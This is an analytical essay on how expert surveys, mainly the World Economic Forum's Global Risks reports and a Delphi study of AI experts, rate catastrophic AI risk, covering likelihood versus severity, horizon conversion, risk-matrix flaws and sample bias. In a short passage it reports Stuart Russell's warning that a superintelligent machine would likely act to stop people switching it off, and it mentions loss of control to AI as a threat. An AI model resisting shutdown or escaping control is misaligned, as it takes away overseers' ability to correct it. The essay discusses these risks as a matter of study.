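# Expert surveys of likelihood and impact as a way to rate catastrophic AI risk over ten years

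## What these surveys ask and what would make an answer usable

Expert risk surveys ask a panel how probable the world's main dangers are, how much harm they would do, or both. The best known is the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), which the World Economic Forum has run for two decades. The United Nations, the insurer AXA and various academic groups run others, and AI now ranks high in many of these surveys. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on a very large scale or help people to cause it. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and these surveys are among the few sources of numbers on the risk.

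The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth of 33 risks over the next ten years. This means only that the executives, officials, academics and others who answered gave AI a higher average severity score than they gave 28 other risks. No respondent put a probability on an AI disaster, because the Forum did not ask for one. Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, writes in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions". The ranking might still be useful, but that depends on what someone wants to do with it and on a few terms that people often confuse.

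### The terms

Likelihood is how probable people think an event is within a stated period, called the horizon. For example, they might think a river has a one-in-ten chance of flooding a town in the next five years. Impact, or severity, is how much harm people expect, such as $50 million in flood damage. Questions about impact can be ambiguous. "How much harm do you expect from floods?" might mean the damage if a flood comes, or the damage after allowing for the good chance that none does. For rare events, these two amounts are very different. The Forum asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which respondents could interpret either way.

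Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For the town, that is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million over five years. (If there are several possible outcomes, the expected loss is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability.) A 1% chance of losing $500 million has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing $50 million. An insurer with thousands of policies can treat these risks as equal, but a town probably shouldn't if it could recover from the smaller loss and not from the larger one.

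A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a town has had four floods in 200 years, its base rate of flooding is 2% a year. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen.

The numbers on an ordinal scale give an order but not distances. Someone who scores floods 6 and fires 3 thinks floods are worse, but not necessarily twice as bad.

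Elicitation is a set procedure for getting judgements from people in a form that others can combine. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan gives the example of asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport takes. He first asks for the longest plausible time, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute drive when he missed his flight. After a little more prodding, he raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best guess last, because people who start from a single figure tend to stay too close to it. A questionnaire that takes a few seconds per risk includes neither the follow-up questions nor this ordering.

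### Ratings, ranks and probabilities

Published survey answers are ratings, ranks or probabilities. A rating is a score on a scale, such as the 1 to 7 scale on which the Forum's respondents score severity. A rank is a place in a list, which the Forum gets by averaging the ratings and sorting the averages. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is within a given period.

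For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts for probabilities. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

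Probabilities for the same kind of event can be sorted into a ranking, but they can't be recovered from it. The fifth-ranked risk may be slightly less likely than the fourth or far less likely. A risk's rank also depends on how the organisers divide risks into categories. The top three risks in the Forum's ten-year ranking are extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems. If the Forum had merged them into a single environmental risk that still came first, AI would have moved from fifth to third without any respondent changing their mind about it.

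Even a probability of catastrophe is not enough to calculate an expected loss. A 10% chance of losing more than $100 billion means an expected loss above $10 billion, but how far above depends on how bad the worst cases are. The threshold treats a loss of $101 billion the same as one a hundred times larger.

### From five years to ten

Saeri and colleagues asked about five years and the Forum about ten, so comparing surveys means changing the horizon. Doubling 10% to get 20% is nearly right here, but the method fails badly for larger numbers (60% would become 120%). The proper route goes through the chance that nothing happens. If the chance of getting through the first five years is 0.9, and the danger per year stays constant, then the chance of getting through the next five is also 0.9. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% for the event.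 In general, if *p* is the probability over *t* years, the probability over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*)

and the same formula turns 10% over five years into about 2.1% for a single year.

All of this assumes that the yearly rate is constant. Credit analysts make the same assumption when they extend a borrower's one-year probability of default to the life of a loan, and the Open Risk Manual's *How to Estimate Lifetime PD from 12 month PD* warns that it may not be realistic. The assumption is reasonable for floods in a stable climate but hard to defend for AI, because the systems, the number of people who use them and the safeguards around them will all change between 2026 and 2035. More capable systems could raise the yearly risk, while safeguards could lower it. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks above 10% fell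 from 18 to five.

The Forum's respondents do not seem to expect a constant risk either. They ranked AI 30th in severity over two years and fifth over ten. The World Economic Forum takes this as a sign that they see the risk as still distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. Severity ranks do not give a yearly rate, but these fit poorly with a constant one. The assumption about the rate matters quite a lot, because a 10% probability over five years becomes 27% over ten if the yearly rate doubles after the first five years, and 15% if it halves.

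Disagreement among experts also affects how a 10% chance over five years converts to a ten-year figure. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example, a tumour with a 2% chance each year of turning malignant, and finds that the long-run answer changes substantially if the 2% is an average over patients with different risks. For an extreme case on a panel, suppose one expert in ten is certain of catastrophe within five years and the other nine rule it out for good. The average is 10% over five years and still 10% over ten. If instead half the panel says 2% and half says 18%, the ten-year average is about 18%, close to the 19% that results from a steady 10% risk in each five-year period. So 19% is a fair first guess if disagreement is moderate and the danger is steady, though the second assumption is the more doubtful one.

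### Why ask people at all

Organisations survey experts because they have to decide before the data arrive. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, notes that data on both the likelihood and magnitude of emerging risks are typically sparse, so policy relies on expert judgement. Waiting for better evidence has its own risks, and that evidence may never arrive. Morgan, who has run many elicitations, defends the practice on these grounds but adds that nobody should treat it as a cheap substitute for doing the science.

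The kind of answer an organisation needs depends on its purpose. The Forum wants to focus leaders' attention, so a rank may be enough. A minister who learns that AI has entered the top ten might ask for a briefing, and its exact position would probably make no difference. Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare AI risks with one another, which earlier surveys had seldom done, so they needed answers on a common scale.

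Setting a budget requires more information. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend on them in proportion to expected harm. That requires estimates of how likely the harm is and how large it would be. It should also require an estimate of how much of the harm the money would remove, since a large risk that spending cannot reduce deserves less money than a smaller one that it can.

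Insurance is the most demanding use for a survey answer. An underwriter needs a probability to calculate a premium, and a ranking such as "fifth of 33" doesn't provide one. Before costs and profit, the premium for a policy that pays out $100 million is $1 million a year if the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, and $3 million if it is 3%. Insurers still follow the rankings. Zurich Insurance Group and the broker Marsh are longstanding partners of the Forum's report, and the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) covered this year's results.

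### Four tests of a usable answer

Anyone who wants to base a decision on one of these answers can put four questions to it.

1. Could two readers agree whether the event happened?
2. Does the answer stand for a definite probability or amount of harm?
3. Is there evidence that answers of this kind are accurate?
4. Would the decision stay the same across the range of disagreement?

Experts need to agree on which event they are rating. One test is whether someone in 2036, with every newspaper and statistical table from the previous ten years, could tell whether the event had happened without using her own judgement. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", but it gives no figure, so she would have to judge what counts as significant. With a threshold of a million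 deaths she could count the dead, although she would still need a rule for deciding which deaths to attribute to AI. Saeri and colleagues also counted outcomes such as "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, and whether these had happened would be a matter of opinion.

Answers need to refer to definite amounts because even specialists can mean very different things by the same word. Morgan reports that members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board, a small group of specialists, wrote down the probabilities they attached to words that the agency planned to use in its cancer guidelines. Their minimum probabilities for "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude, which is the gap between one in ten and one in 100,000. Some members' "likely" overlapped with other members' "not likely". A severity score of 6 out of 7 has the same problem if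 respondents haven't been told how many deaths or dollars a 6 stands for. They can give the same score with different amounts of harm in mind, without anyone noticing.

An answer that lacks a well-defined event or a numerical probability also can't be checked for accuracy. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) points out that research on forecasting is in effect limited to forecasts that have both.

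Passing both does not guarantee accuracy. Morgan collects 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth only 2% of the time. People were overconfident throughout, giving ranges that were too narrow. Physicists have also been overconfident. For over two decades, the margins of error on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the value now accepted. Morgan also doubts that predictive expertise exists at all on some topics, and doubts it more as questions move from natural science towards how people and societies behave, which AI catastrophe depends on heavily.

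It will take a long time to learn which experts are right. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 10% chance over five years and another gives it 1%. If no catastrophe occurs, the first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. A natural alternative is to score people on questions that resolve soon, then trust the best scorers on the distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports an attempt at this with 169 forecasters and 38 resolved questions. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so it gave little help in choosing whom to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would at least build up a track record,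 though on easier questions. For now, Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, which seems right.

An answer with no track record can still be good enough to act on if every plausible value supports the same decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the probability of a $100 billion loss. On expected loss alone, it pays for itself if that probability is above 2%, because half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 30% disagree by a factor of six, but all their estimates are above that threshold. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, the decision depends on which experts one believes, and an average of 8% would hide that.

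For this reason Morgan prefers to show the spread of expert opinion rather than combine it. When experts hold very different theories, the combined figure may not represent anyone's view. A narrow confidence interval around a panel's average doesn't show that spread. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and it would shrink with a larger panel even if the members disagreed just as much. When experts' estimates fall on both sides of the point at which the decision would change, the spread at least shows which number is worth researching further. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes how health economists already use expert judgements this way, to work out which further studies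 would most reduce the uncertainty in a decision.

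## The World Economic Forum's likelihood and impact survey, to 2021

Until 2021 the World Economic Forum collected judgements of both likelihood and impact, so its older results look closer to an expected loss than today's severity ranking does. The earliest came closest. For the Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), a network of experts placed 23 risks on a grid, with likelihood bands from below 1% to above 20% over ten years and severity bands from $2–10 billion to more than $1 trillion. A second grid measured severity in deaths, from 1,600 to more than a million. The network calculated likelihood from past data for the few risks that had enough of it, and relied on expert opinion for the rest. More than 100 business leaders, scientists and other academics contributed to the next edition, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *2008* (2008), a trade press item.

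These bands are crude, but an insurer can use them to estimate expected losses. A risk in the 5–10% column and the $50–250 billion row has an expected loss between $2.5 billion and $25 billion. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009) kept the same bands for a longer list of 36 risks. The Global Risks Perception Survey existed by then, but the Forum used its roughly 120 responses to map links between risks, and placed the risks on the grid by other means.

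### From percentages to ratings

By 2016 the ratings came from the survey and no longer used percentages or dollars. Zurich's *The global risks landscape 2017* (2017) explains that respondents in 2016 scored likelihood from 1 ("not likely to happen") to 7 ("very likely to occur") and impact from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic). It says they were leaders from business, government, academia and non-governmental and international organisations, and members of the Institute of Risk Management. A year later, for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2018* (2018), respondents scored likelihood from 1 to 5 as well. An average of 5 on the old likelihood scale is two-thirds of the way up, which corresponds to about 3.7 on the new one, but only if people use long and short scales in the same way.

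According to an appendix to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), respondents rated each of 30 risks on its likelihood of occurring over the next ten years and the severity of its global impact "if it were to occur". That last phrase removes the ambiguity in the present question. The Forum gave verbal labels only to the two ends of each scale, to avoid steering answers. A note under the report's main chart contradicts the appendix by also labelling the middle impact scores, with 4 as "severe". Either way, no score stood for a probability or for a number of deaths or dollars.

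The Forum received 1,047 responses and based the ratings on the 718 people who scored both likelihood and impact for at least one risk. About 38% of the sample came from business, 21% from academia and 15% from government. About 44% were from Europe, and 13% gave technology as their field of expertise.

To place a risk on the chart, the Forum took two simple averages. If *N* people rated a risk, then

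average likelihood = (sum of the *N* likelihood scores) / *N*

and likewise for impact. The first average gives the risk's horizontal position and the second its vertical position. Two more lines mark the averages over all 30 risks and cut the chart into four boxes, with the likely and severe risks at the top right.

Averaging the likelihood and impact scores separately discards a lot of information. Suppose half a panel gives a risk 5 for both likelihood and impact, while the other half gives it 1 for both. The averages are 3 and 3. They are also 3 and 3 if half the panel thinks the risk certain but trivial (5 and 1) and the other half thinks it remote but catastrophic (1 and 5), or if everyone answers 3 and 3. These panels would give a minister very different advice, but the chart would show the same point for each of them. Averaging also moves the points closer together. The Forum's 2020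 chart marked likelihood only from 2.5 to 4, because the rest of the scale was empty.

### Where AI came in

The Forum's 2007 list had two technological risks, a breakdown of critical information systems and the emergence of dangers from nanotechnology, and did not include AI. By 2020 the Forum placed AI under "adverse consequences of technological advances", which it defined as intended or unintended harm from advances "such as artificial intelligence, geo-engineering and synthetic biology". That category did not make the 2020 top ten for likelihood or impact. The 2021 definition added brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing.

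The category's ratings are hard to convert into ratings for AI. A probability for the whole category would at least put a ceiling on AI's, because the chance that at least one of several technologies causes serious harm can't be lower than the chance that AI does. The category's impact rating sets no such ceiling. Respondents who had in mind the typical technological mishap could have rated the impact as moderate even if they thought an AI catastrophe would be far worse than anything else on the list. Some AI harms also belonged in other categories. A large cyberattack carried out with AI would presumably count as a cyberattack, and the 2021 definition of infrastructure breakdown mentions "AI-intensive systems".

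Two readers could easily disagree about whether the event this category describes had happened. Some technological advance had surely had adverse consequences for somebody before the 2020 survey opened, so a respondent could reasonably have given the category 5 for likelihood without expecting anything dramatic.

The World Economic Forum (2017) published a chapter on AI with a contribution from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He warned that people may specify a machine's objectives badly, and that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to stop anyone switching it off. The chapter called superintelligent systems "only a theoretical threat" for the time being. The Forum's questionnaire gave respondents no way to say whether they agreed.

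### What happens when people combine the scores

The Forum published separate rankings for likelihood and impact and did not multiply the scores. But someone with a limited budget needs a single order of priority, and usually gets one by multiplying the two scores or by starting with the risks in the chart's top-right box. A chart used this way is a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood and impact. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

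In this invented example, a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a score of 4 means a chance between 50% and 90%. An impact score of 2 means between 100 and 10,000 deaths, and a score of 5 means more than a million.

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.1% | 10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10,000 |
| Risk B | 60% | 1,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 600 |

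B ranks first, although A's expected loss is about 17 times larger. The scores understate the differences between them. A would kill 10,000 times as many people as B, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high.

Better bands would help, but a ranking based on multiplied scores would still depend partly on how the levels are numbered. The scales are ordinal, so the top impact score could just as well be 10 as 5. That change would give A a score of 10 and rank it above B, even though nobody had learned anything new about either risk.

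Sorting risks into boxes instead of multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't avoid the problem. Cox describes a two-by-two grid, the same layout as the Forum's chart. Suppose likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, with the dividing lines at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75, so that more likely risks are less harmful. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and harm 0.10 falls in a "medium" box because its likelihood is high. One with likelihood 0.40 and harm 0.35 falls in the "low" box. Their expected losses are 0.065 and 0.14, so the grid ranks them in the wrong order. Every "medium" risk on this line has an expected loss below 0.125, and every "low" one has an expected loss above it. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases because tossing a coin would rank the risks more accurately.

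This matters more if likely risks tend to be mild. The Forum's respondents didn't see them that way. In 2020, they put seven risks, including extreme weather and cyberattacks, in the top ten for both likelihood and impact. But in reality, milder disasters are often more likely. Small floods, for example, are much more common than huge ones. Respondents ranked weapons of mass destruction second for impact in 2020 but outside the top ten for likelihood. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably be a risk of this kind too.

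Cox also shows that if every risk in a grid's top class (usually red) must be larger than every risk in its bottom class (green), no box in the lowest-likelihood column can be red, however severe the harm. That column includes risks with a probability close to zero, whose expected loss is smaller than that of some green risks. A consistent grid therefore has to keep rare catastrophes such as Risk A out of its top class.

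Cox's critics and successors have mostly tried to fix the grid. In a 2012 paper on risk matrices, E. S. Levine recommends logarithmic axes, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. People can then add the scores, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. For example, likelihood scores from 1 to 5 could stand for roughly 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and impact scores for roughly 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths. Risk A now scores 2 + 5 = 7 and Risk B scores 5 + 1 = 6, so A correctly ranks higher. Nijs Jan Duijm (2015) proposes replacing the boxes with a chart that has continuous scales. The Forum's deaths axis was already logarithmic in 2007, when each band began at five times the number where the previous one began.

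The other defence is that ratings are for sorting and discussing risks, not for setting premiums or budgets. The World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015) says that the report "was never intended as a crystal ball". This defence is fair for many purposes. If the organiser of a meeting has 30 risks and time for ten, ratings are a reasonable way to choose, and a grid that meets Cox's conditions does separate the largest risks from the smallest. The defence is weaker for AI, because grids tend to misplace unlikely catastrophes, and a misplaced risk may never reach the agenda.

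### The financial crisis

The World Economic Forum's best-known success was its January 2007 report, which ranked a collapse in asset prices among the top five of 23 risks for both likelihood and impact. The Forum later pointed out that this was about half a year before defaults on American subprime mortgages accelerated. It had noted at the time that house prices in most mature markets had doubled in real terms in ten years, and that many experts feared a major correction. The same risk was in both top fives in 2008, according to a table of past results in the 2020 report. After the crash, the Forum wrote that risks from its previous two editions had "materialized with huge consequences".

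The experts deserve some credit for this, though less than the story suggests. Five risks drawn at random from a list of 23 would include asset prices 22% of the time. This hit therefore favours insight over luck by a factor of at most 4.6, even assuming that experts with real insight would have been certain to put asset prices in the top five for likelihood. The other four in that top five were an oil price shock, a hard landing for the Chinese economy, chronic disease in rich countries and a breakdown of information infrastructure. Oil prices did spike in 2008. China's annual growth stayed above 6%, the threshold the Forum used for this risk in 2009, in each of the following ten years. Chronic disease was already widespread, so it is unclear what would have counted as its "occurring".

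A top-five ranking also gave banks little guidance. The highest likelihood band was "above 20%", which covers both a one-in-four chance and near certainty, and the horizon was ten years. Selling mortgage bonds in 2007 and planning to sell them in 2012 would both have been consistent with the report.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 is a harder case for the survey. Respondents answered the survey for the 2020 report between 5 September and 22 October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases. The World Economic Forum published the results in January 2020, weeks before the outbreak became a pandemic. Infectious diseases ranked tenth of 30 risks for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood.

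It is hard to call the likelihood rank a mistake, because the risks above it included extreme weather, natural disasters, cyberattacks and data theft, all of which happen every year. A respondent could sensibly have ranked ten such risks above a pandemic whether they gave it an 80% chance over the decade or a 2% chance. If respondents had written down those probabilities, the pandemic would have favoured the 80% estimate over the 2% estimate by a factor of 40, but the published rank is consistent with both.

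The impact rank is harder to defend. Respondents put cyberattacks and natural disasters above infectious disease for impact. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and no cyberattack on record has come close to that. But respondents were rating the impact of infectious disease if it occurred, and outbreaks vary enormously. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed about 11,000 people. A respondent thinking of an outbreak that size could have given a moderate score while still expecting a rare pandemic to be far worse. Cox points out that, in general, people can't categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. The same problem applies to AI, whose possible harms range from a local accident to a global disaster.

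If risks near the bottom of the likelihood list kept happening while those near the top didn't, that would be evidence that the panel had the order wrong, provided somebody could say which risks had happened. But a ranking doesn't show how likely each risk is, so a perfect ranking would stay the same if all 30 risks became twice as likely. The 2007 bands did give probabilities, so about 5–10% of the risks in the 5–10% band should have come true by 2017. With only 23 risks, that would have been a weak test of calibration, but the later ratings can't be tested for calibration at all.

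The rankings seem to follow recent events. Pandemics were in the top five for impact in 2007 and 2008, and infectious disease returned to it in 2015, after Ebola had been in the news. In the 2021 report, produced during a pandemic, infectious disease was in the top five for both likelihood and impact. By 2024 it had fallen to 23rd in the two-year ranking and 19th in the ten-year ranking. Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024), who work for Zurich, one of the Forum's partners, point out in *Misperceptions of Risk* that the data on epidemic risk had nevertheless stayed roughly flat. They suggest that people rate a risk as more likely when they have just lived through it.

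Economic risks had faded in a similar way. Granados Franco (2020), the lead author of that year's report, notes in *15 years of risk* that they filled most of the top places in the survey's early years, and that by 2020 all five top risks by likelihood were related to the climate. He gives better climate data as one reason, but also suggests that years of hardship had taught respondents that they could get through economic trouble, and that younger people may no longer see a precarious economy as a risk at all. Better data is a good reason to change a rating, but getting used to a danger is a good reason only if the danger has also become less harmful.

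### Asking scientists the same questions

If ratings depend on people's experience and knowledge, a different panel might give different answers. Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) tested this by surveying scientists on the Forum's 35 risks from that year, using the same definitions and scales from 1 to 5. Future Earth, a network of sustainability researchers, ran the survey in June and July 2021 with the International Science Council and another research group. Of 1,277 people invited, 219 gave usable answers, a response rate of 17%.

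The scientists gave higher average scores than the Forum's respondents for both likelihood and impact on all risks except prolonged economic stagnation and debt crises. The two groups ranked the risks in a broadly similar order, and both put biodiversity loss, the failure of climate action and infectious disease in their top five for likelihood and for impact.

Future Earth read the higher scores as a sign that scientists see more urgency. That may be right, but the scientists scored risks higher overall while ranking them in much the same order, which could also happen if the two groups used the scale differently. If a scientist's 4 means the same as an executive's 3, they don't disagree. A scale with percentages would have resolved this. The scientists who replied may also have been more worried than those who didn't, and their expertise was mostly in environmental risks, where some of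 the widest gaps appeared. The Forum's panel had answered months earlier, but timing is a less likely explanation because a first round of the scientists' survey in 2019 had found a similar gap.

The survey adds little on AI. The scientists did not rank "adverse outcomes of technological advances", the category that included AI, among the ten most likely or the ten most harmful risks. They ranked unequal access to digital technology and the concentration of digital power among the ten most likely risks, but not among the ten most harmful. The organisers invited 250 members of an observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology, but only ten answered, so the scientists who knew most about AI had almost no influence on the averages.

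### The end of the likelihood question

The Forum last asked about likelihood for its 2021 report. More than 650 people rated the likelihood of each risk over the coming decade and its impact if it occurred, according to IISD's *WEF Report Identifies Environmental Degradation, Climate Change Among Top Risks*. The next survey, which ran from 8 September to 12 October 2021, omitted the likelihood question.

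The technical notes to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) describe extensive changes to the survey. Respondents now chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by severity, where "most severe" meant having the potential to do the most damage worldwide within ten years. The Forum gave a risk nine points for each first place, eight for each second place, and so on, then added up the points. A separate question asked when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, with a choice of the next two years, two to five years, or five to ten. This captures some of what a likelihood question does, but asking when a risk will become critical is a poor substitute for asking whether it will. A respondent who thought an AI disaster had a 3% chance of happening, with most of that chance after 2027, would have no suitable answer to choose.

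The World Economic Forum says it introduced the new severity question because people can rank risks "with more confidence" than they can rate them from 1 to 5. That explains the move from ratings to ranks, but not why the Forum stopped asking about likelihood, since respondents could have ranked risks by likelihood too. The Forum gives no other reason in its notes. It has since gone back to asking for severity ratings, but has not brought back the likelihood question.

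Scoring only each respondent's top nine risks also has a drawback. A risk that every respondent ranks tenth gets no points, while one that a tenth of them rank first and the rest leave out of their top nine averages 0.9 points per respondent. The total therefore favors strong concern among a minority over moderate concern among everyone, which could raise or lower AI's ranking depending on how opinion divides.

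Respondents may also have started to factor likelihood into their severity ratings after the survey stopped asking about likelihood. When the survey asked separately about likelihood and about impact "if it were to occur", weapons of mass destruction ranked second for impact. By 2024 they had "almost fallen off the radar", according to Scott and colleagues, who saw no sign that either the weapons or the motives for using them had diminished. Nuclear war had not become much less destructive either. The simplest explanation is that many people now give a risk a lower severity score when they think it unlikely, although the list of risks and the panel had also changed. If so, a severity score for AI mixes how bad respondents think a disaster would be with how likely they think it is, in proportions that probably differ from person to person.

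## The World Economic Forum survey today: AI ranked by severity

In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, which ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025, respondents ranked AI eighth among the most likely crises of 2026, 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth for severity over the next ten. It is hard to say what they were rating when they scored AI, though the ten-year ranking looks like the one to use for catastrophic risk over a decade.

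### The questions

The World Economic Forum first gave respondents a list of 33 risks and asked which one was "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation (tariffs, sanctions and similar measures) came first with 18% of the vote. AI was new to the top ten, with 4%, or about 50 votes.

The 4% is the share of respondents who chose AI, not the probability of an AI crisis. A respondent who gave war a 31% chance of causing a crisis and AI a 30% chance would have voted for war, and so might one who gave AI no chance. The risks ranked near AI had similar shares of the vote. The risk in seventh place also got 4%, the next two below AI got 3%, and a percentage point is only 13 votes.

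Respondents then estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of all 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum ranked the risks by the simple average of these scores. It says severity should take account of harm to populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale, but it doesn't say how to weigh a million deaths against a deep recession. Later questions covered which risks trigger which others, what might reduce them, and the general outlook for the world.

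A respondent who rated every risk over both periods gave 66 scores. The Forum excluded responses that took less than two minutes. That is a low minimum, because someone could meet it while spending under two seconds on each score. Most respondents presumably took longer, but the Forum reports only the minimum.

### One entry for many harms

The World Economic Forum defines "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as the "negative consequences", whether anyone intended them or not, that progress in AI and similar technologies has for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". Generative AI is included. This covers both attacks and accidents, and harm to one person as well as to the world economy. The definition sets no minimum severity, unlike the one for infectious diseases, which mentions "widespread loss of life and economic disruption".

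Read literally, the entry describes something that happened before the survey opened, since AI had already had negative consequences for some people and businesses. The Forum's general definition of a global risk requires significant harm but gives no figure that would rule out smaller cases.

The Forum's chapter on AI suggests what respondents might have had in mind. It discusses an estimate that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20%, and the loss of purpose that might follow. It also covers deepfakes in elections, pollution from data centres, military systems that escalate a crisis within seconds, and small groups that use AI to design bioweapons. It describes loss of control to AI systems as the "ultimate threat". Someone who expects mass unemployment but thinks loss of control is science fiction could give AI a 6, and so could someone who expects loss of control but not mass unemployment.

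At the launch, Saadia Zahidi said the main worries were how weak governance of AI could affect jobs, society and mental health, and that the technology was also becoming a tool of war, according to reporter.gr's Greek news report *Παγκόσμιο Οικονομικό Φόρουμ*. If she is right, much of AI's fifth place may reflect slow damage to ordinary life rather than a disaster that kills a million people.

The scores don't show how many of the people most worried about AI were thinking of a catastrophe, though a follow-up question might have helped. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) asked anyone who gave a risk the top score of 7 what particularly concerned them about it. The Forum's description of the latest questionnaire doesn't mention such a follow-up.

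Some AI harms also fall under other entries. The definition of unemployment includes "displacement due to automation", and a respondent who worries mainly about AI-generated fakes might give a high score to misinformation, which ranked fourth over ten years, rather than to AI. AI's score could therefore understate respondents' total worry about AI.

### Who answered

The World Economic Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, the "more than 1,300 experts" in its publicity. Besides the two-minute rule, it required at least one answer that wasn't about the respondent's background, and it used browser cookies and IP addresses to catch people who had answered more than once. Only 1,105 of the 1,302 rated the severity of any risk, and fewer may have rated AI, since respondents could skip risks.

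About 38% of respondents came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. Europe and North America accounted for 56% and Eastern Asia for 6%, a small share for a region that includes China, one of the two leading AI powers. Just over half of respondents were 50 or older.

The Forum finds respondents through its own network. In its notes on the previous survey, the Forum wrote that responses came from its "multistakeholder communities". It doesn't say how many people it invited, so outsiders can't work out a response rate. People who fill in a questionnaire about global risks may well worry about those risks more than their colleagues do, and nobody can correct for that without knowing something about the people who didn't reply.

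It is also unclear how many respondents know much about AI. The Forum asked about their areas of expertise, but its charts of the latest sample don't show the answers. In the survey for the 2020 report, 13% gave technology as their field. The same share of the latest sample would be about 170 people, many of whom would work on something other than AI. If a quarter of those 170 were AI specialists, the sample would include about 40.

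Forty specialists would have had very little influence on the result. If all 1,105 people had rated AI, and the forty had all given it a 7 instead of a 5, the average would have gone up by 0.07. AI's fifth place is therefore best understood as the view of senior generalists, and it contains almost no information about what AI researchers think. The generalists' view isn't necessarily worse, because specialists know the systems better but may overrate the importance of their own field.

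### Two horizons, one survey

AI ranks 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The same people gave both sets of scores in the same questionnaire, so the difference between the two ranks is not a rise in the rankings over time. Much of the coverage made it sound like one. The *Indian Express* (2026), in its guide to the report's top risks, wrote that AI had "jumped from 30th to fifth in the 10-year outlook".

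Goldstuck (2026), in *AI climbs the WEF risk ladder as trust erodes*, describes the two horizons correctly in the text, but the headline alone would mislead readers. IT-Online's *Geoeconomic risks rise in new age of competition* (2026) also describes AI as "climbing" from one horizon to the other. The journalists' wording is partly understandable, because the Forum's key findings describe AI as the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time".

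To see how the ranking has really changed, one has to compare the ten-year results from different years.

| Report | Entry that covered AI | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adverse technological advances | 8th |
| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Outside the top ten |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 6th |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 6th |
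| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 5th |

The 2022 figure in the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) isn't really comparable with the rest. It seems to come from that year's question about when a risk would become critical, and it covers other technologies as well as AI. AI first had its own entry in the 2024 report and has risen one place since then.

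AI's rise of one place between the 2025 and 2026 reports is weak evidence of a change in how respondents rated it. Natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, so misinformation and AI, which had been just below, each moved up by one. This could have happened whether respondents scored AI higher than the year before, lower, or the same. The panel also changed, from 780 people rating severity for the 2025 report to 1,105 for the 2026 one.

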